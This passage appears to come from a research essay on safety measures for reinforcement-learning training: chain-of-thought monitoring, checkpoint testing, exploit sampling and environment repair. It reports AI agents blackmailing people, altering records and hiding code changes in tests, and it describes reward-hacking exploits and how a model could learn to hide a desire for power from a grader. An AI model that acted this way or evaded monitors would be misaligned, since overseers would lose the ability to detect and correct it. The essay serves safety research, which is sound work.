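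Their experiments suggest what to put in the training data. Examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. Training on the tests themselves can make their results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In summer 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up describing other failures by agents, including altered records and hidden code changes.

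If the elicitation view holds, early shaping should help by making harmful behaviour rarer when RL begins, but it may only delay that behaviour. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1. An exploit that starts at 1% of rollouts reaches half of them after 48 updates, and one that starts at 0.1% gets there after 72. A tenfold reduction therefore delays the exploit by 24 updates in a run that may last thousands, unless the exploit becomes so rare that the run never samples it. If the elicitation view is wrong, training documents can't cover behaviour that nobody has thought of, so their value depends on whether the model applies general principles from them to new situations. The results on unfamiliar dilemmas are mildly encouraging, but they come from small models without RL.

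### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. A great advantage of this monitoring is that nobody needs to list the possible exploits beforehand. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict what a model is doing, such as whether it is cheating. OpenAI measured it in 24 environments in December 2025. In some, researchers added a hint and checked whether the monitor could detect that the model had used it. In others, they checked whether the monitor could identify the method the model had used, or predict a known property of the result. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its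 actions and answers. In two of OpenAI's frontier RL runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed about level. OpenAI warned that much larger runs could still reduce it.

The early rise is less reassuring than it looks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the rise depends heavily on the training data and doesn't follow from better reasoning. The paper attributes it mainly to sharpening and to closer attention to the prompt. The models didn't start relying more on what they wrote, so a monitor may find the text more informative even though it has no more influence on the answer.

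Developers can also damage this safeguard by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's graders could see the model's chain of thought (CoT) during some RL. A model might then learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader. OpenAI found no measurable change in monitorability, and Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that little harm was done. The same mistake affected 8% of RL episodes for three of Anthropic's models.

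The review also describes a failure that OpenAI's tests could miss. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen about 15 times per million rollouts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning stayed otherwise readable. A monitor might still catch it planning a particular harmful act, but developers would have lost an early warning. People outside the companies don't know how much RL this would take, partly because the companies keep the size of their runs secret.

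If the elicitation view holds, the model's reasoning should generally stay readable, because the model keeps using ways of thinking it learned from human text. If the view fails, the reasoning could look normal but leave out new kinds of judgement the model learned through reinforcement learning.

However, the safeguard of readable reasoning could disappear even if the view holds. A participant in the July debate pointed out that the transformer, today's usual design, is popular because it makes pretraining efficient, and that it also pushes models to reason in words. Once RL accounts for most of the training compute, developers will have less reason to keep that design, even if RL contributes little to the model's abilities.

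Developers can help keep a model's reasoning monitorable by not showing it to graders and by checking automatically that they haven't, as OpenAI now does. They can also choose a smaller model that reasons for longer, which OpenAI found can give nearly the same ability with better monitorability, though it uses more computation for each answer. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it did also helps, mostly because of what it writes in its reasoning before it replies.

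### Searching for exploits before the run

Of the safety measures, sampling the base model depends most on the elicitation view. The text-game experiments, where RL had an even chance of teaching a behaviour with about 35 expected successful groups, suggest a rough sampling budget. A tester needs about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with frequency $p$ at least once. A behaviour expected to turn up 35 times in the planned run should therefore appear in a test about 9% as large (3/35). For a run of R1-Zero's size, the test would need roughly 450,000 rollouts.

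That is expensive but possible, and software can do most of the reading by keeping only the attempts that pass the training checker but fail a stricter one. However, the figure of 35 comes from tiny models. Behaviours with a one-in-ten chance of being learned would also need a test about 30% as large as the training run. For long exploits, testers should also sample each step separately.

If reinforcement learning no longer mostly elicits what a model already knows, finding no exploits in the starting model is only weak evidence about the exploits that matter most. Even if it does, testing the starting model shows only how it behaves before the run. A developer who relies on this test alone could become more confident without being any safer.

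### Testing early checkpoints

Testing the model at intervals during RL catches behaviour that has become reachable since RL began. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment revealed several problems, including the blackmail problem.

If the elicitation view holds, early measurements should also help predict later behavior, as SimHack's forecasts for a known flaw suggest. The tests have to be frequent, because an exploit growing at the rate in the earlier example could go from 1% to half of all rollouts between two tests 100 updates apart. If the view fails, forecasts from early checkpoints become less reliable, but the tests can still detect a new ability before it is common. Testers should include tasks the model can't yet do and look for progress on individual steps of those tasks.

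Testing only one early checkpoint can mislead under either outcome. In OpenAI's experiment, the copy trained on misaligned documents first became more aligned during RL on the multiple-choice scenarios, then less aligned. Someone who tested it only halfway through would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the finished model.

### Monitoring and repairing the run

Monitoring rollouts covers behavior that tests leave out, because the rollouts come from the actual training tasks. But it can produce many false alarms. Suppose an exploit occurs once per 100,000 rollouts, or about 53 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's. A monitor that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of rollouts without the exploit would produce about 42 true alarms and 5,300 false ones. Grouping the alarms by task would help, since a flaw in one environment tends to produce the same exploit repeatedly.

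Developers should use these alarms to find and fix flawed tasks. If they instead penalise the model for reasoning that the monitor flags, they create the same pressure to hide things as the accidental grading did.

Repairing environments works under both outcomes, because RL doesn't strengthen an exploit that earns no reward, whether or not the base model already knew it. When developers suspect that an environment is causing a problem, they can compare training with and without it, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as part of their standard process. If the elicitation view holds, developers can find signs of many flaws in advance by sampling the base model. If it fails, they will find more of the flaws only during the run, and each repair may push the model towards a more elaborate exploit, so they have to keep monitoring as they make repairs. Where a flaw is too difficult to remove,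 inoculation prompting may at least limit how far the bad habit spreads.

The ratings below are judgements. Early shaping gets a yes because it takes fairly few resources, but the yes is qualified because nobody has shown that its effects last through large-scale RL on tasks with exploitable flaws.

| Measure | If the elicitation view holds | If it fails | Worth taking under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
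| Sampling the base for exploits | Works well with enough samples, especially step by step | Misses new exploits and may give false confidence | No |
| Shaping dispositions through pretraining data | Makes harmful behaviour rarer at the start, perhaps only delaying it | Helps only if general principles carry over | Yes, as a supplement |
| Testing early checkpoints | Gives useful forecasts if tests are frequent | Gives warnings, but poorer forecasts | Yes |
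| Reading the model's reasoning | Probably durable while models reason in words | Useful, but may leave out new kinds of judgement | Yes |
| Monitoring during the run | Catches known exploits as they spread | Can catch exploits that nobody listed | Yes |
| Repairing environments | Removes the reward for exploits, many of them predictable | Still removes the reward, but only after someone finds the flaw | Yes |
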